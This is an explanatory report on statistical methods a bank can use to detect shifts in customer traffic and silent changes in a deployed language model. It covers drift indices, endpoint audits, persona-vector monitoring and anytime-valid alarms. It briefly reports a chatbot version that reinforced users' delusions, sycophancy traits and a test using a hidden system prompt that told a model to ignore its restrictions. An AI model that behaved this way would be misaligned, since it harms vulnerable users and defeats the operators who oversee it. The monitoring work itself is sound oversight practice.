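Many firms follow a rule of thumb that an index below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean that the model needs rebuilding. By this rule, the model may have needed rebuilding in March, but no action was needed in June.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis about credit scoring. Lewis used them in an example, without tying them to a particular size of shift or allowing for chance. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use the thresholds without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

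How often the index crosses a threshold by chance depends on sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 with ten equal categories and no real change, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6 percent of them. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) found that in samples of 1,000 or more it never reached even 0.10 by chance in a million simulations at each size. A threshold of 0.25 would therefore cause frequent false alarms on a small slice of the bank's traffic and miss unusual changes in the whole.

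The choice of categories also affects the index. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten categories start at 10 percent each and then alternate between 5 and 15 percent, which gives an index of 0.275. If an analyst merges neighbouring pairs into five categories, each holds 20 percent both before and after the change, so the index is zero.

Statistical theory gives a better threshold for telling a real change from chance. When nothing has changed and the reference shares are known exactly, the index multiplied by the number of messages approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are categories. With three topics and 1,000 messages, chance alone pushes the index above 0.006 only 5 percent of the time. June's 0.06 is about ten times that, so the change in the mix was almost certainly real. With 100,000 messages, however, the threshold drops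 to 0.00006, and the bank would get alarms for differences too small to matter in practice.

Potgieter and colleagues solve this by checking whether any category has moved by more than a tolerable amount. They also show how to work out the consequences of a given tolerance. In the bank's case, the reference failure rates are 5, 10 and 30 percent, which add up to 45. If no topic's share moves by more than 5 points, the change in mix can alter average adherence by at most 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 points. The bank can therefore choose its tolerance by deciding how large a drop in adherence it would accept.

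These calculations assume that messages arrive independently, which is unrealistic for a bank. A failed payment system can produce thousands of similar questions in an afternoon. The bank should therefore base its threshold on how much its own index normally varies. It can calculate the index for 26 ordinary weeks outside the reference window, then investigate any later week whose index exceeds the highest of those values. If nothing changes and the weeks are comparable, each new week has about a 1 in 27 chance of exceeding it, or roughly two false alarms a year.

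Small slices vary more from week to week, so each slice needs its own threshold. The bank should also check the 26 weeks it counts as ordinary for unusual events, because a major outage in that period would make the threshold too high to catch much else.

### Training a classifier to tell old messages from new

A change in wording within a topic doesn't affect the topic shares. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse a test that doesn't need predefined categories:

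1. Label a sample of old messages 0 and an equal number of new ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the messages set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If nothing has changed, the classifier has nothing to learn and should get about half of the labels right. With 1,000 messages set aside for testing, its accuracy would exceed 52.6 percent by chance 5 percent of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula implies that if the classifier's true accuracy is 54 percent, the test has an 81 percent chance of detecting the change.

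The classifier's accuracy also indicates how large the difference is. Between the reference window and March, 20 percent of the traffic moved from one topic to another, so a classifier that knew only the topic could be right at most 60 percent of the time. For June, when 10 percent moved, the limit is 55 percent. If the bank's classifier reaches 75 percent, something besides the topics must have changed.

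The classifier may be separating old messages from new by something trivial, such as a date, a product name or a greeting that the bank's app has started to insert. The bank should remove such clues where it can, and keep all of one customer's messages in either the training set or the test set so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising the customer.

To find out what changed, staff can read the messages that the classifier is most confident are new. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) suggests also checking how well the deployed model handles them. If it does badly, the shift may be harmful. This is a good way to find problems, but these are the most unusual new messages, so the bank shouldn't use them to estimate adherence across all new traffic.

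In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments on images, the most sensitive tests compared the outputs of a classifier already trained for its normal task. A classifier trained to separate old data from new was more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful. If these results carry over to text, the bank should use its topic classifier to detect shifts and the old-versus-new classifier to find examples of them.

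Other methods, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare embeddings without training a classifier. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a newer test designed for samples of unequal size. It pools the old and new texts and counts how many old ones have another old one as their nearest neighbour. With 900 old messages and 100 new ones from the same source, about 90 percent of the old messages should. A higher share suggests that the new messages lie apart from the old ones. The test performed competitively at detecting machine-written text and hallucinations, but those results don't show how well it would work on a bank's live messages.

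### Vocabulary, structure and meaning

*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) splits text drift into three kinds. Vocabulary drift measures how unexpected a text's content words are, given their frequencies in the training data. Structural drift does the same for sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. Semantic drift measures whether the same words have different meanings in the text and the training data, by comparing their embeddings in each.

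The researchers trained models to classify product reviews as positive or negative, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used each kind of drift to predict the models' accuracy on other product categories, later years or other sources of text. The table gives the error of these predictions as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy wouldn't change, so lower is better.

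| Measure | Reviews, other products | Reviews, later years | Sentence pairs, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 51.8 | 105.8 | 81.5 |
| Structure | 91.4 | 146.1 | 80.6 |
| Meaning | 58.4 | 110.4 | 79.1 |
| All three together | 52.4 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| Distance in fine-tuned embeddings | 81.9 | 236.7 | 141.9 |

The column for later years is closest to the bank's situation. In that column, each of the three measures alone predicted worse than assuming no change, although together they did somewhat better. There was also little to predict, since accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average across years and 1 to 2 points in the other tests. In many cases accuracy rose on the unfamiliar data.

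I wouldn't use these measures to estimate adherence, especially since the study covered models that choose labels, not models that write replies. They can still help the bank describe a shift. High vocabulary drift with little structural drift might come from a new product name, while the reverse might mean customers have started pasting in forms.

### Why the size of a shift doesn't reveal the harm

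Podkopaev and Ramdas distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones and argue that alarms should go off only for harmful ones. In one of their examples, a category shrinks from 70 to 30 percent of the data, but a model that separates the categories well stays accurate. A similar benign shift at the bank would be a rush of questions about holiday opening hours, which the assistant answers correctly.

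A harmful shift can produce a much smaller index. If fraud messages double from 1 to 2 percent of traffic, the index is only about 0.007. If their share stays the same but customers describe a new scam that the assistant misunderstands, the topic index is zero. The index is based on message counts, not on how much a bad reply harms the customer.

Seegmiller and Preum studied the connection between shift and harm in real chatbot traffic. They took the first prompt from each of 479,000 WildChat conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024, and compared the prompts across time, user groups and regions. One of their measures, MAUVE, compares how two sets of texts are distributed among clusters of embeddings. It runs from 0 for very different sets to 1 for identical ones.

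They then fine-tuned three open-weight models on prompts and replies from one period, group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged each model's replies against those of a version of the same model whose training data included the population being tested.

| Comparison | MAUVE | Model trained on other data loses | It wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
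| Between user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Between regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – |

By this measure, user groups differed from each other slightly less than time periods did, yet the models lost about twice as often across user groups. Regions differed far more than user groups did, but the models lost at almost the same rate. A bank that ranked these shifts by size would badly misjudge how much they mattered.

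The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the competing models in the tests across time could both learn from the earlier months, whereas the user groups and regions had separate training data. The results for user groups may also be lopsided partly because some heavy users sent variations of the same prompt, so the winning model may have trained on near copies of its test questions. Within the tests across time, where the set-up was more consistent, both the shift and the loss rate tended to grow as the training data got older. A growing shift is therefore a reason to grade more replies, even if the bank can't predict from its size how many will be bad.

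A monitor needs its own baseline, since even random samples of the same traffic scored 0.96 instead of 1. The choice of measure also matters, because when Seegmiller and Preum tried perplexity as well, different user groups scored as slightly more alike than random samples.

### How far live messages lie from the preference data

The bank can check whether preference tuning covered a live message by embedding the prompts from its preference pairs and measuring the distance from the message to the nearest prompt. Comparing live messages with messages from the release window doesn't show this, because the assistant may have received questions on release day that resembled nothing in its preference data.

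The bank also needs to know what distance is normal. It can set aside some preference prompts, measure their distances to the remaining ones, and choose a threshold that 95 percent of them fall within. If live messages resembled the preference data, about 5 percent would fall beyond the threshold. Suppose 12 percent did at release and 21 percent do now. The bank should grade a sample from each side of the threshold. If adherence is 93 percent within it and 81 percent beyond it, the bank has good reason to collect new comparisons for the messages beyond it. If the rates are the same, the gap in coverage may be harmless.

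The distance to the nearest preference prompt is more useful here than the average distance to all of them. A fraud message may closely match 30 fraud prompts and still be far from the average, because most of the prompts concern accounts. Seegmiller and Preum's other embedding measure, the Δ-score, has a similar limitation. It estimates how often a random new prompt is at least as typical of the old data as a random old prompt, with 0.5 meaning no shift. A low score can therefore come from new prompts that are unusual but still close to some old ones.

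Evidence that distance predicts failure is mixed. Chang and colleagues ranked examples by how likely the model was to get them right, and scored the rankings on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings based on average distances in the fine-tuned model's own embeddings scored 0.68 to 0.83 on unfamiliar data, while those based on distances from the same model before fine-tuning scored only 0.51 to 0.56. A firm with the weights can therefore use distance to choose which replies to grade first, though the earlier table shows that it shouldn't convert distances into an expected accuracy. A bank that relies on a general embedding model should expect weaker guidance, and should also grade some randomly chosen replies.

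A nearby prompt also doesn't guarantee that tuning taught the right behaviour. For each preference, the bank should count only the pairs whose answers differ in that respect.

An API customer usually can't see the provider's preference data, so it can check coverage only against its own comparisons. It can also run the same check on its probe set. If more and more live messages lie far from every probe, the bank needs to add new probes, because a steady score on the old ones covers less of what its customers now ask.

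## Testing whether the served model has changed

Customers ask the bank's assistant different questions each month, so its adherence on live traffic can change even if the served system doesn't. Resending a fixed set of probe prompts removes that source of change. In the invented June figures, a probe set with 100 loan prompts would have shown adherence dropping from about 70 to 40 percent, regardless of what customers asked that month.

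Once the bank has ruled out a change in the judge, any remaining difference comes from the served system or chance. The bank can learn how much chance contributes by sending each probe at least twice on the same day.

### Asking the same questions again

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. In one task, the models had to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

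GPT-4 had stopped showing its working, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to think step by step, its accuracy fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 percent between versions, so most of the loss came from ignoring that instruction. The result also depended on the choice of numbers. Half were prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite, so it would have scored almost 100 percent on composite numbers alone. The bank's true-premise twins guard against the same kind of mistake.

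OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, so this study compared known releases and didn't uncover a silent change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that the researchers also measured how often a version's answers disagreed when a question was repeated, which was 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time. It adds that neither this study nor several later ones stated how small a change they could detect.

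Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger change under a single API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In 20-turn conversations, another language model played a trusting user who drifted towards conspiracy theories or mania. A GPT-5 judge counted harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back, and weighted each by its strength. In August 2025 harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one. In October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about the same ratio.

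The researchers ran only the October test. They took the August results from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, and kept only the same 14 opening prompts. Differences between the two set-ups could have contributed to the reversal, but this is less likely because GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same between the two dates. The prompts were also fixed only for the first turn, because the simulated user responded to what the assistant wrote. The size of the reversal depends on the grader. In October, human graders found only about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour.

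The name is an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. A bank that built its assistant on the alias would have had no warning of this change.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the chat website. Human graders found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as on the website, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. The bank should therefore send its probes through the same route that its customers' messages take, with the same system prompt and document retrieval.

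### Separating a change from daily variation

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. For policies that presidents had carried out, scored on an 11-point scale, two same-day scores differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini models and 0.55 for Mistral's.

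Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the order of the policies, which he shuffled each day but kept the same for both of that day's runs. The bank can avoid this noise by keeping each probe identical down to the last character and starting each one in a new conversation.

Against this background, he found three changes:

- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data. Its comments were about 16 percent longer on those days, and it rated hypothetical reforms as less effective. Its scores for real policies changed little.
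- After Mistral moved his account to a new interface, its comments on real policies grew from about 31 to 90 characters, its confidence fell by about a point, and its scores became milder. The change lasted for the rest of the month.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave more neutral scores and was less confident. Its comments stayed the same length, and it reported the same training date as before.

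Vasilyev picked the five unusual Opus days after seeing the data, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern, so he also compared all the days before the release with all those after it. 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. He doesn't know what caused the episode. The results come from consumer chat services, which may change more often than a pinned API version.

A bank that had tracked only the length of replies would have noticed the first two changes and missed the third.

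### Comparing whole distributions of replies

Graded probes detect only changes that the rubric covers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a broader test of whether two sets of replies could have come from the same system. One set comes from the endpoint, the address where customers send requests. The other comes from a reference, which can be the published weights of an open model or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

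The test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that needs only samples from each. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two replies are. With their definition, for replies to the same prompt,

MMD = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the endpoint − 2 × average similarity between the two

The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two reference replies match at 12 positions, two endpoint replies at 14, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply at 9. Before scaling, the discrepancy is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the two systems were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero.

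Samples from identical systems rarely give exactly zero, so the bank needs to know how large a value chance could produce. In a permutation test, it does the following:

1. Pool the replies to each prompt and shuffle the labels "reference" and "endpoint".
2. Compute the discrepancy for the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Count how often a shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

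If only 12 of the 1,000 shuffles reach the real value, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1.2 percent of the time. For their main power figures, the researchers instead estimated what chance produces by drawing fresh pairs of samples from the reference. The bank can't do that if its reference is last year's endpoint, so it has to shuffle, which may reduce the test's power somewhat.

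In simulations, Gao and colleagues had five open models continue 25 Wikipedia passages, sampling an average of 10 continuations per passage. They compared the outputs with those of quantized versions of the same models and versions with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent, but it was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

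The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosts, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and adds that no host saw the results before publication.

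*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test's power fell short of the median for quantized versions of smaller models, staying below 20 percent. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing were about 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing. Models asked about their own size or precision answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time.

### Tests that need fewer queries

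*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires only one endpoint reply per prompt, but also a local copy of the model. The tester generates 100 replies to the same prompt with the local copy, then scores these and the endpoint's reply by how unexpected their tokens are under the local copy. If the endpoint's reply scores higher than 97 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.97. Over 100 prompts, an unchanged model's ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cluster at either end suggests a change.

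The rank test was compared with the string-kernel test using 100 endpoint queries each, with varying shares of replies from a substitute model. Averaged over all shares, the rank test's power against 4-bit versions of three models was 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the string-kernel test. Neither test reliably caught 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. Both were better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its restrictions, with average power of at least 0.75.

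A bank that rents a closed model can't run the rank test, because it has no local copy. For this situation, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, designed a test that uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the output. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but on these prompts rounding and other small variations make the output alternate between the tied tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time.

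To find border inputs, the operator sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different tokens. It then stores 50 samples for each of five of these prompts, and later draws three new samples for each. If two tokens are exactly tied for each prompt, an unchanged model would still give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is only weak evidence of a change. It would happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

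On a benchmark of fine-tuned, pruned and noise-altered models, the test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best alternative that uses only text scored 61 percent at the same cost. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A host's public changelog directly confirmed one, in which Together AI had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model.

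| | String kernel | Rank-based | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint queries per check | 250 in the main simulations | 100 | 15 |
| Access to the endpoint | Text | Text | First token, at a temperature near zero |
| Reference | Stored or fresh replies | Local copy of the model | Stored first tokens |
| Reported performance | 77.4% median power | 0.39–0.64 average power against 4-bit versions | 0.90 chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one |
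| Main limitation | Sensitive to formatting | Needs the weights | About a fifth of endpoints had no usable prompts |

The performance figures use different measures and different kinds of change, so they don't rank the three tests.

### A changed distribution and a changed preference

All three tests check whether the outputs have changed, not whether the assistant follows its guidelines less often. Differences in the serving software alone can trigger a test. Zhu and colleagues found that the string-kernel test flagged a Mistral endpoint in every trial because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. One missing character shifts every later character, so two otherwise identical replies hardly match. Restoring the space cut the share of trials flagged to 21 percent.

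Running the same model on a different type of graphics processor had a much smaller effect. The string-kernel test was positive in 8 to 14 percent of trials, compared with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Either the hardware made a slight difference or the test gave too many false alarms. The border-input test is designed to be sensitive, and Chauvin and colleagues list new graphics software and compiler settings among the changes that can affect a model's output.

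A large distance doesn't prove serious harm either. Gao and colleagues found that string-kernel distance accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between models on a coding test. Some pairs were far apart because both models failed in different ways.

The opposite error matters more to the bank. Suppose the assistant used to correct 95 percent of false premises and now corrects 85 percent, so that a share ε = 0.10 of its replies has switched from correcting the mistake to ignoring it. The MMD defined above is a squared distance, so

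MMD after the change = ε² × MMD between correcting and ignoring replies

The signal is 1 percent of what a complete switch would produce. The test also averages over prompts, so if only one prompt in 25 contains a false premise, the signal shrinks by another factor of 25, to 1/2,500. A graded set of false-premise probes would show the same change as a drop of 10 percentage points.

A test may miss a change in how the model handles false premises if none of its prompts contains one, no matter how many responses it samples. But changes to the weights often affect other behaviour too. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code and could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. A new line in the system prompt or a new safety filter could have a much narrower effect.

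The bank can therefore use a cheap change test as a trigger. It reruns its preference probes as soon as the test detects a change, and also on a schedule in case the test misses one. If the probes show no loss, the bank should collect new reference samples for the change test, because the test would otherwise keep detecting the same change. The bank should still use the release-day replies as the standard for its preferences.

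### Reading the model's internal state

A firm that holds the weights can also look for changes in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The usual method starts by finding a direction linked to a trait, often called a persona vector. For sycophancy, the firm collects replies that flatter the user and replies that don't, records the activations at one layer for each, and subtracts the averages:

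v = average activation for sycophantic replies − average activation for other replies

It then measures how far a new activation h points in that direction:

score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Trait-space monitoring scores several traits at once, which gives each version of the model a profile. To compare two versions, the firm should first run the same stored text through both, so that different wording can't cause a difference in score. It should then score each version's own replies.

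The direction can also move when the weights change. If an update rotated the sycophancy direction by 60 degrees without weakening the trait, its strength measured along the old direction would halve, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The firm might then wrongly conclude that the model had become less sycophantic. Recomputing v with the new weights and measuring the angle between the old and new directions would reveal the rotation.

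Elcock and colleagues found a link between internal and behavioural changes, which suggests that such readings can be informative, at least in small models. But a test that only adds artificial noise to a model's weights or activations can't show how well a monitor would detect a real update, which changes them in a structured way. Internal readings can also fail to match the model's answers, and they don't detect changes made by a filter that alters a reply after the model has written it. The firm should treat a shift in a trait score as a reason to run the graded probes for that trait.

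## Sampling, thresholds and alarms

Suppose the bank grades 200 live replies before an update and 200 after it, and adherence falls from 90 to 87 percent. Two samples of that size would differ by three points or more about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. The bank needs to know how many replies to grade to distinguish a fall of a given size from chance, and how to check every week without raising false alarms.

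### How many answers to grade

If the true adherence rate is p, the rate in a random sample of n answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical size of its chance error. The difference between two windows of n answers each includes the chance error of both, so its standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the bank treats a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. An unchanged assistant would then cause a false alarm in 5 percent of comparisons. But if the true fall were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all samples would show a smaller one and the bank would miss it. To catch the fall 80 percent of the time, the bank needs it to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because chance reduces the measured fall by more than that only 20 percent of the time. The two numbers add up to 2.8. Setting the fall d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving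 for n gives

n = 2p(1 − p)(2.8/d)²

At 90 percent adherence, detecting a 5-point fall takes about 560 answers in each window. A 1-point fall takes about 14,100, and a 0.4-point fall about 88,000. To detect a fall half as large, the bank must grade four times as many answers.

The formula uses the same p for both windows, so it slightly underestimates the sample needed to detect large falls. Grades vary more at 85 percent adherence than at 90, so detecting the 5-point fall takes about 680 answers per window. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. Ten replies from one conversation give the bank less information than ten from separate conversations, so it should sample one reply per conversation.

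The bank has to grade the release window only once, so it can use a larger sample there. With 5,000 graded answers from release, about 300 new ones are enough to detect a 5-point fall. But the release sample has its own chance error, so the bank couldn't reliably detect a fall of less than about 1.2 points, however many new answers it graded.

On a probe set, the same prompts appear in both windows, so the bank can compare the grades prompt by prompt. If a share f of the prompts changes grade in either direction, the bank needs n = f(2.8/d)² prompts to detect a fall of d. Two independent samples at 90 percent adherence correspond to an f of 18 percent. If only 8 percent of probes change grade, about 250 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point fall.

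### Sampling rare and costly cases

In the earlier invented example, fraud messages made up 1 percent of traffic, and a fall in adherence on them from 90 to 50 percent lowered the overall rate by 0.4 percentage points. To detect that drop in the overall rate, the bank would have to grade 88,000 of its 100,000 monthly conversations. If it graded only fraud messages, about 25 in each window would be enough.

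A random sample of 600 conversations contains only about six fraud messages, however. The bank could instead grade 200 fraud messages and 400 others. It then has to weight the results by each group's share of traffic. If adherence is 50 percent on fraud messages and 90 percent on the rest, the plain average of the 600 grades is 76.7 percent, which describes the sample and not the traffic. The weighted average is

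0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.6 percent

The standard error of the overall rate rises from about 1.2 points to 1.5, but the standard error for fraud messages falls from about 20 points to 3.5.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source Python library that includes several ways of choosing a sample. One is Neyman allocation, in which each slice's share of the sample is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its grades. This makes the overall average as precise as possible, but it would assign only about ten of the bank's 600 gradings to fraud. The bank should therefore set a minimum for each slice according to the harm a bad reply can do, and use the formula to distribute the rest.

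Another option is active sampling, which favours replies that the judge scores with low confidence. The bank then weights each graded reply by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a reply with a 2 percent chance counts as 50 replies and one with a 50 percent chance counts as two. Every reply needs some chance of selection, including those scored with high confidence, or the bank would never find the judge's mistakes among them. Similarly, the topic classifier will miss some fraud messages, which the bank can find only if it keeps sampling the rest of the traffic.

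### Combining a judge with human grades

Human grading is expensive, and a judge's grades are cheap but biased. Prediction-powered inference combines them:

estimate = judge's average on all traffic + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on a labelled subset

The first term uses the large sample, and the second corrects the judge's bias. Suppose the judge grades 5,000 replies and fails 18 percent of them. People and the judge then both grade another 400 replies. The judge fails 5 percent that people pass and passes 2 percent that people fail, so the people's failure rate is 3 points lower than the judge's. The estimated failure rate is therefore 18 − 3 = 15 percent.

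The human grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or 1.8 points. The combined estimate has two sources of error, the judge's average and the correction:

√(0.18 × 0.82/5,000 + (0.07 − 0.03²)/400) ≈ 1.4 points

The correction is fairly precise because it varies only where the judge and the people disagree. The 400 human grades now give as much precision as about 630 would on their own, a figure that Martinon and colleagues call the effective sample size.

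A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the disagreement rose to 20 percent with the same average difference, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and the bank would get a more precise estimate from the human grades alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the error. A weight of zero gives the human average, and a weight of one gives the formula above. With enough labels, the result is never less precise than human grades alone. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.65, which reduces the standard error to 1.2 points.

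The bank gains more when the judge's grades correlate more closely with human grades. In the library's simulations with 500 human labels and 1,000 further replies graded only by the judge, the human labels were equivalent to about 1,100 when the correlation was 0.9, but only about 500 when it was 0.1.

The estimate's margin of error is valid however bad the judge is, and it doesn't depend on old estimates of the judge's error rates, because the bank collects new human grades each time. The human-graded replies must be a random sample of the same traffic, and the method treats the human grades as correct. The bank also mustn't use those 400 replies to tune the judge's rubric, since the judge would then appear more accurate than it is on the other 5,000. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels for the usual margins of error, and 50 in each slice if the bank analyses slices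 separately. For smaller samples, their library can estimate the error by resampling the data.

### False alarms from checking every week

A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate keeps that rate if the bank runs it once. If it runs 52 independent weekly tests on an assistant that never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93 percent

Weekly tests aren't fully independent if they all use the same release sample. This somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but a release sample that scored high by chance can cause false alarms week after week.

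Li measured false alarms on the stored replies that a monitor regrades to check its judge. A rolling test at the 5 percent level, repeated after every new grade, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of unchanged streams (those where the judge stayed the same) on one dataset and 67 percent on the other. The older Page-Hinkley method reduced these rates to 8 and 3 percent after Li set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams. But it detected a real, subtle change of judge in only 8 percent of runs on the first dataset and 40 percent on the second.

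The bank could make each test stricter, for example by dividing the 5 percent among all the weeks in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this wastes data, because it treats each week as a new test when most of the evidence is the same as the week before. If each week's share is half the previous week's, the margin of error doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

### Bounds that allow repeated checks

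An anytime-valid method keeps its stated false-alarm rate however often the bank looks at the data. The standard explanation uses a gambler. Suppose the bank tolerates a failure rate of 15 percent, and the gambler starts with £1 and bets before each graded reply that it will fail. Each failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.68, and each pass multiplies it by 0.88. If 15 percent of replies fail, the average multiplier is

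0.15 × 1.68 + 0.85 × 0.88 = 1

The gambler therefore can't expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if the game never ends. So the bank can check the total after every reply and raise an alarm at £20, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

If the failure rate rises to 25 percent, the money grows by about 3.4 percent per reply in the long run and reaches £20 after about 90 replies. If the rate rises to only 20 percent, even the best bet would take about 330 replies. No method can do much better, because detection speed has a limit that depends on how different the old and new behaviour are. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives this limit, which applies even to someone who knows both behaviours in advance.

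In practice the new failure rate is unknown, so the monitor averages over bets of different sizes. It can also run the game against every possible failure rate. The rates against which the gambler has not yet reached £20 remain plausible, and the lowest of them is an anytime-valid lower bound on the true rate.

The same idea works for comparing two versions of a model, if the bank can still run the old one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) sends each new prompt to both versions, scores the replies, and trains a small neural network to bet on a difference between the scores. The operator decides beforehand how large a difference to accept.

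### Monitoring for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds to detect only shifts that do enough harm:

1. Choose the largest acceptable rise in the failure rate and the total chance of a false alarm.
2. Use graded replies from release to calculate an upper bound on the original failure rate.
3. After each new batch of grades, calculate an anytime-valid lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began.
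4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the acceptable rise.

If the average failure rate never rises by more than the acceptable amount, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays within the limit from step 1. The method requires grades with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as 0 and 1, and independently sampled replies. It works even if the mix of messages and the assistant's behaviour keep changing and the grades arrive late.

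Uncertainty about the failure rate at release makes the monitor less sensitive. In one simulation, the upper bound from 1,000 examples was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. If the bank measured a 10 percent failure rate at release, had the same uncertainty and tolerated a rise of 5 points, the alarm would sound only once the lower bound on the failure rate after release passed 17.5 percent.

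The researchers tested the method on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerated rise of 10 points. Only one of the distortions they applied, a shift in the digits' position, consistently did harm, although people would probably find it the least troublesome. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. Because the tests used image classifiers with known answers, they support the statistics more than any particular use with a chatbot.

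In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the human grading by using the prediction-powered estimate in the same procedure. They describe the guarantee as assumption-free. It assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy or the form of the shift, but it requires independent samples, grades within a fixed range and some correct human labels at every step. The method must also set the judge's weight using only earlier data, because a weight chosen after seeing the current grades could favour an alarm.

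In their main language-model experiment, a small Qwen model answered exam-style questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that the model couldn't answer, and the average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the version that used only human labels. The judge therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. With the weight adjusted during monitoring, better judges led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model.

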